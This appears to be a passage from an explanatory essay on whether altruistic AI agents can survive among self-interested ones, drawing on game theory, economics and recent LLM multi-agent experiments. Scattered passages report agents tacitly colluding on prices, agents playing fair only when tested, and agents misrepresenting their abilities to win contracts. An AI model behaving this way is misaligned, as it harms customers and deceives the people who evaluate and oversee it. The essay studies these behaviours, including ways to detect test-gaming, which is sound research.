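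Christiano is right about the story as Critch wrote it. In that story, the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of numbers that training shaped for productive business, so the companies are pursuing goals that no shareholder chose. The story therefore doesn't show that fully aligned agents would drive us to extinction. Critch's multiplication also assumes that nobody corrects the faults along the way. But his broader point, that competition can make people give up the chance to correct faults, doesn't depend on any one AI being badly misaligned. Real companies can also fail their owners without AI. As another commenter noted, a firm can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

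If developers could align individual AIs, they might not have to solve the bargaining problem themselves. A third commenter suggested that people could ask their aligned AIs to design more cooperative ones. The AIs would have a reason to do this if they thought their rivals might do the same. Critch thinks researchers should work on bargaining now, because the competition could start before anyone has aligned AIs well enough to give them the job.

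In *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), the research group AI Impacts gives a more modest example of how AI could intensify competition. Shoppers don't compare every price, so companies have some room to treat their workers better than they have to. If AI tools compared prices perfectly, only the cheapest seller might survive, and many workers could be worse off to save customers a few pence.

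AI Impacts also raises two objections to the idea that such pressures could destroy humanity. The first is that it knows of no case in which they have led to anything nearly that bad. The second is that AI might weaken some of them. For example, countries may race to build weapons partly because they don't know who is ahead, and better information about each other's progress could give them less reason to race. But the lack of a precedent is only limited comfort, because people ran the companies and governments that competed in the past, and Critch's story is about what happens when people no longer run them.

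## When altruists can survive among the self-interested and restrain them

Hendrycks expects selfish AI agents to displace generous ones, while Altman and Brin expect most agents to restrain the dangerous few. Biologists and economists have studied a simpler version of this disagreement for decades, using games they can solve on paper. Altruists die out in some of these games and take over in others, so whether altruistic AI agents survive depends largely on which games their interactions resemble.

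### One meeting between strangers

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as someone who pays a cost *c* so that someone else gets a benefit *b*. A defector pays nothing and helps nobody. For example, if an agent in the seaside town releases a spare hold worth £1 to its own user and £3 to another traveller, then *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. Suppose two agents meet once, and each decides whether to help the other. The table uses these values to show the payoff to the agent on the left.

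| | Other agent helps | Other agent doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 2 | −1 |
| Doesn't help | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the standoff between people and an AI in Salib and Goldstein's model. An agent gains 1 by not helping, whatever the other agent does.

Suppose a share *x* of all agents are altruists who always help, the rest are self-interested and never help, and they meet at random. An altruist's average payoff is 2*x* − (1 − *x*) = 3*x* − 1, and a self-interested agent's is 3*x*. The altruist always gets 1 less, so if agents with higher payoffs leave more copies, altruists disappear. For example, if each agent leaves copies in proportion to 10 plus its payoff, altruists who start as half the population fall to 47.7% after one round and below 1% after about 46.

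The self-interested agents lose too, because the average payoff is 2*x*, which falls to zero as the altruists disappear. Nowak points out that a population of cooperators has the highest average payoff and a population of defectors has the lowest, so selection steadily lowers this population's average payoff. The altruists can't prevent this because they keep helping agents that never help anyone.

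### When altruists find each other

Assortment can save the altruists. Suppose an agent is certain to meet its own type in a share *r* of its meetings, and the rest are random. An altruist then meets another altruist with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, while a self-interested agent meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. Their payoffs are

altruist: 3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − 1

self-interested agent: 3(1 − *r*)*x*

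The difference is 3*r* − 1, so altruists spread if *r* is above 1/3. In general, they spread if *rb* is greater than *c*. This condition doesn't depend on the share *x*, so even a handful of altruists could take over if they were selective enough about whom they interact with.

This is the kinship condition that Hendrycks uses, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, with *r* as relatedness. Two brothers share a given gene by descent with probability 1/2, and two cousins with probability 1/8. Selection therefore favours helping a brother but not a cousin when the recipient gains three times what the helper loses.

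Unrelated agents can also deal mostly with their own kind because of where they are. In Nowak's model of agents who deal only with fixed neighbours, *b*/*c* must exceed the average number of neighbours for selection to favour cooperation. With our numbers, agents could have only two neighbours each, as on a ring. A booking agent that can write to every landlord on the coast has far more. In another of his models, agents live in groups that split when they are full, and a group of cooperators grows faster than a group of defectors. If there are *m* groups of up to *n* agents each, *b*/*c* must exceed 1 + *n*/*m*. With our numbers and groups of up to 20, there would have to be more than ten groups. This result holds only when selection is weak and groups rarely split.

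Assortment also lowers the payoff for self-interested agents. If half the agents are altruists, a self-interested agent gets 1.5 when meetings are random but only 0.75 when *r* is 1/2, because it receives less help. Nothing stops it from stealing, however.

### When helping also helps the helper

Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. If either digs, both get home, which is worth 3 points to each. A driver who digs alone loses 1 point, and if both dig, each loses half a point. Two booking agents are in a similar position if both want to know whether a landlord is genuine and either could pay for a check that both could use.

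A digger gets 2.5 with another digger and 2 with somebody who just sits in the car. The one in the car gets 3 with a digger and nothing with another idler. If a share *x* of drivers dig, the average payoffs are

digger: 2.5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 0.5*x*

idler: 3*x*

These are equal when *x* is 0.8. Digging has the higher payoff when fewer than 80% of drivers dig, so diggers spread, but idling has the higher payoff when more do. The two types therefore settle at four diggers to one idler, with an average payoff of 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 that everyone would get if everyone dug.

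If the effort of digging rose from 1 to 2, the share of diggers would fall from 80% to 50%. If the effort rose above 3, nobody would dig alone.

This is encouraging for getting useful work done in a market with freeloaders, but the digging needn't be altruistic. A purely self-interested driver who expects the other not to dig would dig, because doing so gains them 2. A population of identical self-interested drivers could reach the same result if each dug four times out of five.

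### Meeting again

In 1981, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the classic analysis of a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same two players. They focused on a conditional cooperator called tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat had won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments.

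Suppose there is a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. Two conditional cooperators help each other every time and each get 2 a round, or an expected total of 20. When a conditional cooperator meets a constant defector, it loses 1 in the first round and then stops helping. The defector gains 3 in that round and nothing afterwards.

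| | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 20 | −1 |
| Constant defector | 3 | 0 |

If agents meet at random and a share *x* of them are conditional cooperators, a conditional cooperator gets 20*x* − (1 − *x*), or 21*x* − 1, on average, and a defector gets 3*x*. Conditional cooperators do better when *x* is more than 1/18, or about 5.6%, and above that share they will spread until the defectors are gone.

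With a 0.5 chance of another round, the expected number of rounds is only two. Two conditional cooperators then get 4 each, and the other payoffs stay the same. A conditional cooperator gets 5*x* − 1 against 3*x* for a defector, so its type needs more than half the population. If *w* is the chance of another round, the general condition with our numbers is

*x* > (1 − *w*) / 2*w*

When *w* is 1/3, the required share is 100%. Below that, conditional cooperation can't survive, which agrees with Nowak's rule that *w* must exceed *c*/*b*.

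A few conditional cooperators among defectors would still die out, because they would rarely meet each other. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that they could survive by arriving in a cluster. In the ten-round case, rare conditional cooperators that have a share *r* of their meetings with each other get about 21*r* − 1, while the defectors around them get about nothing. They can therefore spread if *r* is above 1/21, or just under 5%, compared with the 33% that unconditional altruists need.

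Unconditional altruists can make a market profitable for defectors again. In a population where everyone helps, nobody can tell them from conditional cooperators, and both types get 20. But a defector gets 30 from ten rounds with an unconditional altruist and only 3 from ten with a conditional cooperator. If unconditional altruists make up a share *u* of the population, a new defector gets 3 + 27*u* on average, which is more than 20 once *u* passes 63%.

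Conditional cooperators that play tit-for-tat can go on punishing each other for a long time after one of them fails to help by mistake. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two times out of three with our numbers. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move when it is doing well and otherwise changes it. It is better than tit-for-tat at keeping cooperation going, but worse at starting it among defectors.

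Agents that never meet twice can use reputation instead. Suppose a conditional cooperator helps strangers unless it knows they are defectors, and it has probability *q* of knowing a defector's record. The algebra is the same as before, with *q* in place of *w*. A 90% chance of knowing the record again gives a threshold of 1/18, and a 50% chance gives a threshold of 1/2.

That is probably too optimistic for a large, open market. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports a model in which reputation leads individuals to help in only about 40% of encounters, even when the benefit is four times the cost and groups are isolated. When individuals move between groups, the rate falls almost to zero.

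### What happens in mixed groups of people

A conditional cooperator that helps only because it expects future favours is self-interested. Fehr and Fischbacher focus more on what they call strong reciprocators, people who will give up resources to reward helpers and punish cheats even when they can't gain anything from it. These people are altruistic in the sense used here, although they are willing to harm cheats.

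Economists often study altruism and self-interest with a public goods game. For example, four people might each get £20, which they can keep or pay into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot by 60% and shares it equally, so each pound paid in returns 40p to everyone, including the person who paid it. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with £32. If one keeps his money while the others pay in all of theirs, he ends up with £44 and they get £24 each. Keeping his £20 rather than paying it in gains him £12 whatever the others do.

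In the original experiments, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment*, Fehr and Gächter had people play a game like this for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds in which players could pay to punish each other. Eighteen groups changed members every round, and ten stayed together. Contributions began at a little over half of what people had. They fell without punishment, but when players could punish, contributions rose quickly to almost 100% in groups that stayed together, and also rose among players who knew they would never meet the same person twice. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter again found that cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't.

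Something similar happened outside the laboratory during the British miners' strike of 1984. According to an account Fehr and Gachter quote, mining communities boycotted the shops and cinemas of people who supported a rival union and threw them out of football teams, bands and choirs.

Contributions collapse without punishment even though not everyone is selfish. In games played only once, people typically contribute 40% to 60% of their money. Fehr and Fischbacher attribute the decline to a mix of free riders, who pay nothing, and conditional cooperators, who pay more if they expect others to. If people expect others to contribute 80%, they contribute 50% on average, partly because some contribute nothing. Next time they expect 50% and contribute about 30%, and contributions keep falling. A few egoists can lead many altruists to behave like egoists. In theory, even a clear majority of strong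 reciprocators can end up contributing nothing.

Altruists who withhold their own contributions punish everybody, including other altruists. Targeted punishment lets them hurt only the free rider. In several of these experiments, £1 spent on punishment costs the target £3. In the example above, three contributors could then cancel the free rider's £12 gain by spending £4 between them. If £1 of punishment took away only 50p, they would have to spend £24, leaving each of them with £16, less than the £20 they started with.

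Fehr and Fischbacher say that a minority of strong reciprocators can discipline a selfish majority when direct punishment is possible. For example, one punisher might face three egoists. If the egoists believe the threat of punishment, they all pay into the pot and the punisher spends nothing. If one or two hold out, the punisher can afford the £4 it takes to punish each of them. But if all three hold out, punishing them would take £12, and the punisher gets back only £8 from the pot. The outcome therefore depends on what the egoists expect as much as on the number of altruists.

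Some people will punish an offence that didn't affect them. In one experiment, an allocator had 100 units of money to share with a recipient who had none. An onlooker with 50 units could pay to reduce the allocator's income, which fell by three units for each unit the onlooker spent. When the allocator gave away less than half, 55% of onlookers punished, and between 70% and 80% of recipients had expected punishment.

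Most people also behave better when others are watching. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which people decided whether to help somebody who could never return the favour. Those who couldn't earn a reputation helped 37% of the time, and those who could helped 74%, so around half of the help in the second group may have come from concern for reputation. People also give less when each unit that reaches somebody else costs them more.

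Large groups are harder to discipline. Even in a group of four to eight, a few selfish players can undermine conditional cooperation, because it is stable only if cooperation stops as soon as anyone defects. Fehr and Fischbacher simulated 64 competing groups, with group sizes from two to 512, over 2,000 generations. Without punishment, cooperation broke down in groups of 16 or more. When members could punish defectors, groups of 32 still cooperated 40% of the time, but cooperators gained by leaving the punishment to others. When members could also punish those who failed to punish, groups of several hundred cooperated 70% to 80% of the time.

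These simulations assume that groups compete and that people imitate those who succeed. Fehr and Fischbacher admit that far too many of the experiments used students from rich countries. Behaviour also varies a lot between societies. In experiments on dividing a sum of money, the Hadza of Tanzania often punished unfair offers, while the Machiguenga of Peru showed little concern about fair sharing.

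### An altruist in business

A firm can restrain its rivals just by charging lower prices, without punishing them. Economists have studied this in markets where a state-owned firm that aims to maximise public welfare competes with profit-seeking private firms. *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) gave the standard model, and *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) explains it in detail.

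Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. A firm that makes *q* units has costs of *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs it about *q*. Both firms choose their output at the same time. A profit-seeking firm A earns

(100 − *q*A − *q*B)*q*A − *q*A²/2

Firm A's profit is highest when a small change in *q*A makes no difference to it, which means 100 − *q*B = 3*q*A. If firm B also wants profits, both firms make 25 units. The price is 50, and each firm earns 50 × 25 − 25²/2 = 937.5.

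Now suppose firm A maximises the total gain to customers and both firms. It should keep producing as long as somebody will pay more for another unit than it costs to make, so it stops when that cost, *q*A, equals the price, 100 − *q*A − *q*B. Firm B still follows 100 − *q*A = 3*q*B. A therefore makes 40 units and B makes 20, at a price of 40. The altruist, A, earns 40 × 40 − 800 = 800, and B earns 40 × 20 − 200 = 600.

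The altruist gives up some profit, since with B's output at 20 it could have earned about 1,067 by making 27 units. It still earns more than its rival because it sells twice as much. If each firm also had a fixed cost of 700, only the rival would lose money. Whether selection favours the altruist depends on how investors judge firms. Without the fixed cost, the altruist spends 800 to make a profit of 800, while its rival spends 200 to make a profit of 600, so an investor who wants the best return on each pound would choose the rival.

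Even an altruistic firm can do more good by giving its own profit somewhat more weight than other people's gains. Suppose firm A maximises its own profit plus *w* times everybody else's gain, where *w* is the weight on other people from the holiday-room example. The total gain is highest at *w* = 0.8. A then produces a little less and leaves more to B, which can make extra units more cheaply because its output is smaller. Poyago-Theotoky describes a more general result of this kind, which Matsumura proved in 1998. In the table, customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

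| | Price | A earns | B earns | Customers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms collude | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 2,800 |
| Both seek profit | 50 | 937.5 | 937.5 | 1,250 | 3,125 |
| A is an altruist, *w* = 0.8 | 42.9 | 893 | 689 | 1,633 | 3,214 |
| A is an altruist, *w* = 1 | 40 | 800 | 600 | 1,800 | 3,200 |

The row on collusion shows a limit of the earlier games, which treat cooperation as good because they leave out everyone outside the pair. Two sellers who cooperate on prices do so at their customers' expense. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report a simulation in which two agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly set prices. When told not to undermine profits, the agents gradually raised their prices to the monopoly level and sometimes above it, without communicating. Agents trained to ask what would happen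 if everyone acted as they did resisted stable collusion, and moved towards competitive prices when encouraged to explore.

An altruistic firm also becomes less useful as the number of rivals grows. With three profit-seeking rivals and the same costs, total welfare is 3,878 if the altruist maximises welfare and 3,889 if it seeks profit too. De Fraja and Delbono found that, in general, a welfare-maximiser facing enough private firms does best by behaving like a profit-maximiser. The altruist makes its last units at a cost of about 29, when its rivals could have made them for about 14. Customers are still better off with an altruist, because the price is 29 if it maximises welfare and 33 if it seeks profit. The result therefore depends on counting a pound of profit as equal to a pound saved by a customer.

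The altruist's own earnings depend heavily on costs. Suppose each unit costs both firms 40, however many they make. Two profit-seekers would charge 60 and earn 400 each. An altruist would make 60 units and sell them at 40, which would leave its rival no profitable sales but earn the altruist nothing. If it had any fixed costs, it would lose money and need a donor or a subsidy to survive.

If altruism raises costs, the rival can profit from it. Suppose an altruist's units cost 10 each, perhaps because of safety checks, and its rival's cost nothing. The altruist sells 80 units and the rival sells 10, all at a price of 10. The altruist breaks even and the rival earns 100. Customers benefit, because two profit-seekers with no costs would have charged 33. But the altruist has no profit to spend on growth, and its less careful rival does. Poyago-Theotoky says the evidence is mixed on whether real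 state-owned firms are less efficient than private ones.

### What copying, disguise and speed could change

The price-cutting firm doesn't need to know anything about its rival's motives. In most of the other examples, altruists need to recognise who they are dealing with, expect to meet them again, and be able to punish them without ruining themselves. What altruists give up to help must also be small compared with the good it does. AI agents differ from people in ways that could make each of these conditions easier or harder to meet.

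**Copying** could let conditional cooperators get established. They need to make up 1/18 of the population when they expect ten rounds. A rare mutation would struggle to reach that share, but in a market of a million agents, a large company could reach it by releasing about 56,000 copies in an afternoon. Copies that recognise each other could also help only each other, which would raise *r* well above 1/3. However, copies of an agent that cares nothing for people could spread and help each other in the same way.

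Copying lowers both *w* and *q* if an agent can abandon a bad name and return under a new one. It may also reduce altruists' profits. Each extra copy of an agent often costs about as much to run as the last, which is closer to the case of constant unit costs, where the altruist earned nothing. A shortage of chips would make costs rise with output again and leave the altruist some profit.

Developers can also choose which type to copy. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas and games about trust and fairness in 50 sessions. Its estimated aversion to having more than its partner was 0.67, compared with 0.24 in people, and its choices barely responded to changes in the payoffs. They call such models "nice but naïve". GPT-4o therefore looks more like an unconditional altruist than a conditional cooperator, and a market full of such agents could be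 very profitable for cheats. But a few hundred training examples were enough to make it either more principled or self-interested, so a careful developer could easily change a model's type, as could a criminal with a model he can retrain.

**Disguise** mainly makes defectors harder to recognize. Suppose conditional cooperators have a 90% chance of identifying a defector, and better disguises cut this to 45%. The share of the population they need to survive rises from 1/18 (about 6%) to 61%. If the chance falls below a third, they can't survive however common they are. People have always had this problem, because language can spread lies as well as reputations. AI agents might reduce it by showing each other their code, though in Ely and Szentes's model even slightly noisy inspection lets small deviations spread.

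Chen and colleagues propose catching agents that play fairly only during a test by varying the payoffs and the story around them, so that an agent can't memorise the right answers. They also suggest looking for agents that play fair in the same way whatever the stakes, since this could be a sign that they are playing fair only for the test. They would treat software that detects tests the way the law treats devices for cheating on emissions tests.

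**Speed** gives agents more chances to meet again. If two agents expect to trade a thousand times before they part, the chance of another trade after each one (*w*) is 0.999, and conditional cooperators need to make up only about 0.05% of the population. Speed helps them only if the same partners keep trading. If a warning took an hour to spread, a fraudulent agent that took a £400 deposit from a new victim every second would collect £1.44 million in that time.

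Fast agents also have less time to correct mistakes. If two people using tit-for-tat fall out by accident, they can talk it over after a few bad deals, but two agents could retaliate thousands of times before their owners noticed. Chen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the flash crash of 2010, which no trading program was designed to cause. A more forgiving agent would end the retaliation sooner, but it would also be easier to exploit.

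## What mixed groups of AI agents do in experiments

The players in the previous section's games are people or follow simple rules, but since about 2024 researchers have also used language models as players. In GovSim, an early example, agents talked while drawing on a shared resource such as a fishing lake. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game of giving over ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise the next. Newer experiments use larger groups and mix altruistic agents with selfish ones.

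### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested mixed groups of up to 256 agents. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. In half of the requests they asked for an altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategy, and in the other half for a selfish, self-interested, opportunistic or individualistic one. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned the description into a short program.

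The programs played each game for 20 rounds. The public goods game works as in the previous section, but each player has one unit per round and the pot doubles. In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster, and preventing it is worth two units to each player. In the third game, players take a little or a lot from a stock that regrows, like a forest. If they all take a lot in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19 rounds. The programs saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't recognise each other, talk, or punish anyone in particular.

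Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After four games, each user looked at the results of another user picked at random and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Users copied an equally successful peer half the time, and would have copied one with the largest possible payoff advantage only 73% of the time. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% for the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% for the highest.

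| | Altruistic users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Altruistic users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% in the collective risk game is worse than it looks, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24% on the same scale.

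Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because chance sometimes puts altruists together. If half of all users are altruists, an altruist in a group of four will have three altruist partners one time in eight. That group does very well, and other users copy its members. This chance assortment kept altruists at around half of the population in two of the three games. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 of an altruist's partners are altruists is practically zero.

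But under these rules, players also lose more by contributing in a large group. If the units were pounds, each pound paid into the pot would become £2, split equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributed £1 would get back 50p of it and lose 50p. In a group of 64, the player would get back about 3p and lose about 97p. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the collapse came from the size of the group and how much from the larger loss.

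The models also differed greatly when Willis and colleagues fixed the share of altruists and left out the copying. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when about 40% of the strategies were altruistic, while Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish. With the shared stock, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix, so a test with four copies would not have revealed that in groups of 64 even its altruists achieved only half of the possible welfare.

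The simulation leaves out users' habits and loyalties and the effort of switching, all of which keep real users from simply copying whoever earned more. Changing the strength of selection changed the results, though larger groups remained more likely to end badly. Willis and colleagues present their findings as a sign of the risks, not a forecast.

### One bad partner at a table of six

In Huynh, Pham and colleagues' *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), different models played a collective risk game together. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a known risk that they all lose everything. A fair share is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

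Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributes almost exactly its fair share, and groups of six copies always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributes 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. When Qwen replaced one of the six Gemini copies, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Grok 4.20 contributes far more than its share, and adding one Grok to five Qwens was enough for the group to reach the target in most games. The other models earned more than Grok when they played in the same group, and most of them contributed less when the group included more Groks. GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 units when there was any risk, but only 10.5 when it played with five Groks.

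Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. The result depended on the number of agents. With six agents, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen, and at a 90% risk the group reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% from picking a model at random. With 30 agents, who met at random in groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight.

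Suppose five players pay 20 units each, the sixth pays 18, and the risk of disaster is 90%. The pool is 118, just short of the target. The five have a one-in-ten chance of keeping 20 units, so they can expect 2 each, and the sixth can expect 2.2. The sixth does better than the others in the group, but all six would have kept 20 if the sixth had also paid 20. The free rider therefore looks like a success if agents compare themselves only with others in their group, but like a failure if they can also see groups where everyone paid.

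A larger population helped here, whereas larger groups did harm in Willis and colleagues' simulation. The two findings are compatible because Huynh and colleagues added more tables but kept each one at six seats. Gemini's advantage was not very robust, since it could disappear when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models from the competition.

### Altruists and selfish agents at the same lake

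*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares altruistic, selfish and half-and-half groups whose members fish from a shared lake. Each agent decides how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount every round, and starves if its savings run out. It can also use some of its savings to punish another agent, see how some of the others are doing, and vote on a rule for the group. The run ends when the fish run out or the first agent starves, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

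The fish population regrows three times as fast in the rich version of the lake as in the harsh one. If the lake can hold 1,000 fish and has 500, 150 new fish appear per round in the rich version and 50 in the harsh one.

Gupta and colleagues first ran the simulation with ten simple programs that followed fixed rules. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh lake. Evenly mixed groups lasted longest in the rich one, because their members started with a wider range of habits and so had more good ones to copy. This is one of the few results in which a mixed group did better than an altruistic one.

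It didn't carry over reliably to language models. In the harsh lake, altruistic groups lasted longer if they ran on one of three larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o, but groups running on smaller models soon collapsed whatever their initial attitude. In the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because the altruists sometimes caught too little to eat. Half-and-half groups were not consistently the best. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted in the rich lake, compared with 2% for the share of altruists. Each combination was run only ten times, for at most 50 rounds.

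Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models without some of the ways agents could influence each other. Groups that could neither see how others were doing nor vote on a rule lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could learn from successful neighbours, but not vote, lasted only about 18. Groups that could vote, but not learn from their neighbours, lasted 27 rounds, and those that started out selfish lasted 38. Copying successful neighbours can be dangerous when agents share a lake, because an agent that overfishes may be the most successful for a while. Willis and colleagues' users, who had no way to agree on a rule, faced much the same problem.

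When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment for the simple programs after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed sooner, as it did among people in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. Gupta's team did not run the same test on language models.

### Whether the models are altruistic

A model can look generous without being altruistic. Huynh and colleagues included games in which the risk of disaster was zero, so paying into the pool helped nobody. Four of their five models paid anyway, from 18 units for Qwen to 37 for Grok. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9, but only 0.3 when the wording was more neutral and it was told that only its own final cash mattered. This looks more like a habit of paying a fair share than concern for the other players.

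The same doubt applies to any experiment that assigns motives through prompts. When Willis and colleagues ask a model for an altruistic strategy, they get the model's prediction of what an altruist would do. An agent that had become altruistic or selfish through training might act differently, especially if its instructions conflicted with its training.

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) studied what models do when nobody tells them to be altruistic or selfish. They placed 225 agents in a city of nine districts, each with room for 50. Residents are happiest when their district is half full, and they mind crowding less than emptiness. Everyone is therefore happiest with 25 residents in every district, but an agent who moves from a district with 20 residents to one with 30 gains 0.08 points of happiness, while the neighbours in the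 two districts lose a total of 1.36 points.

Li and colleagues divide the models into two types. They call Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models "Altruistic Optimizers", because their cities always reached the ideal. They call o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists". The two OpenAI models achieved only about 86% of the possible happiness, and almost none of their moves were altruistic. Adding a public message board raised o1-mini's score to 93%. The message its agents approved of most asked residents to stay put and keep the districts balanced. The board made almost no difference to o3-mini.

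These labels call for caution. The prompt asked agents to consider the city's happiness as well as their own, so some of the altruism may be obedience. Li and colleagues also count a move as altruistic if it helps others and leaves the mover no worse off, which is a looser definition than the one used here. Their percentages may rest on very few moves. For example, they class 53.8% of Gemini's moves as altruistic and 38.5% as good for everyone, which is what 7 and 5 moves out of 13 would give. Every city ran on a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how the altruists would fare among egoists.

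The agents in these games also had nothing real to lose. In December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich tried to create real stakes by offering to buy computing services from OpenAI (*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, 2023). The most capable model they tested, text-davinci-003, took the largest payment 92% of the time when nobody else was involved. When it could share the payment, it typically gave about a third to other AI models, but 22% to the human experimenter and 24% to charity.

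It would be worrying if later models also favoured other AIs, since Hendrycks expects AIs' altruism to exclude people. But this model is very old, and it probably had no real stake in its choices, because the money went to OpenAI and nothing happened to the model if it chose badly.

### What a market pays for

In Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues' *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), twenty agents answered the same difficult arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Agents could go bankrupt, although they didn't know they could. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one and gave it a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

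One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other version had no fines but charged one unit for each token, or piece of text, that an agent wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the agents that wrote out their working, which were more accurate, went bankrupt. At first, the average agent wrote about 309 tokens per question, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent wrote 160 and was still losing money.

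Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy seemed to rise in that version too, from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. Rewording the instructions may therefore have improved them by itself, which would explain part of the rise to 94%. It would also make the fall to 10% more striking, because selection would have had to overcome that improvement.

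None of these agents had a selfish motive. They had no memory, and nobody told them how the market paid or whether their answers were right. The market removed accuracy because it took tokens and buyers paid nothing extra for it. Concern for strangers could disappear in the same way. Checking whether a booking will harm another traveller takes extra work, and the agent's customer may not want to pay for that. But the market with fines shows that selection can quickly produce careful agents if somebody makes carelessness expensive.

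Pilgrim and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents adapted more actively to competition. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained agents to compete for an audience's approval, and the training also increased the agents' harmful behaviour. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions while bidding for contracts. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. In a 2026 experiment by Tian, two sellers used an AI adviser's guidance to coordinate their prices. In all three experiments, competition rewarded behaviour that customers would not have chosen, although the agents could also have changed in better ways.

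### Neighbours, reputations and contracts

In theory, cooperation can survive among selfish agents if they keep dealing with the same few neighbours. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated, with LLM agents, an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open-weights models and chose Llama 4 for most of the work because its average level of cooperation was closest to the people's.

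Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that Llama 4 agents on a grid, with about four neighbours each, cooperated 29% of the time if they kept the same neighbours and 24% if the neighbours changed every round. On a less regular network, the agents cooperated 31% of the time with fixed neighbours and 36% with changing ones. People cooperated about eight percentage points more with fixed neighbours on both networks. So fixed neighbours alone may not be enough to make these agents cooperate more. The agents were also much more alike than the people were, which would leave fewer unusually cooperative agents for selection to favour.

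In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to each get as many points as it could for itself. The models played four dilemmas for two or three players, in every possible combination.

With nothing to encourage cooperation, the newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who gradually switched to the models that scored best. Eventually no users were left on GPT-4o, and everybody's payoffs fell. The theory predicts this outcome for an agent that cooperates with everyone.

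The table shows how the results changed under each arrangement. Players score 0% if they all defect and 100% if they all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent record | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 23% | not tested |
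| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

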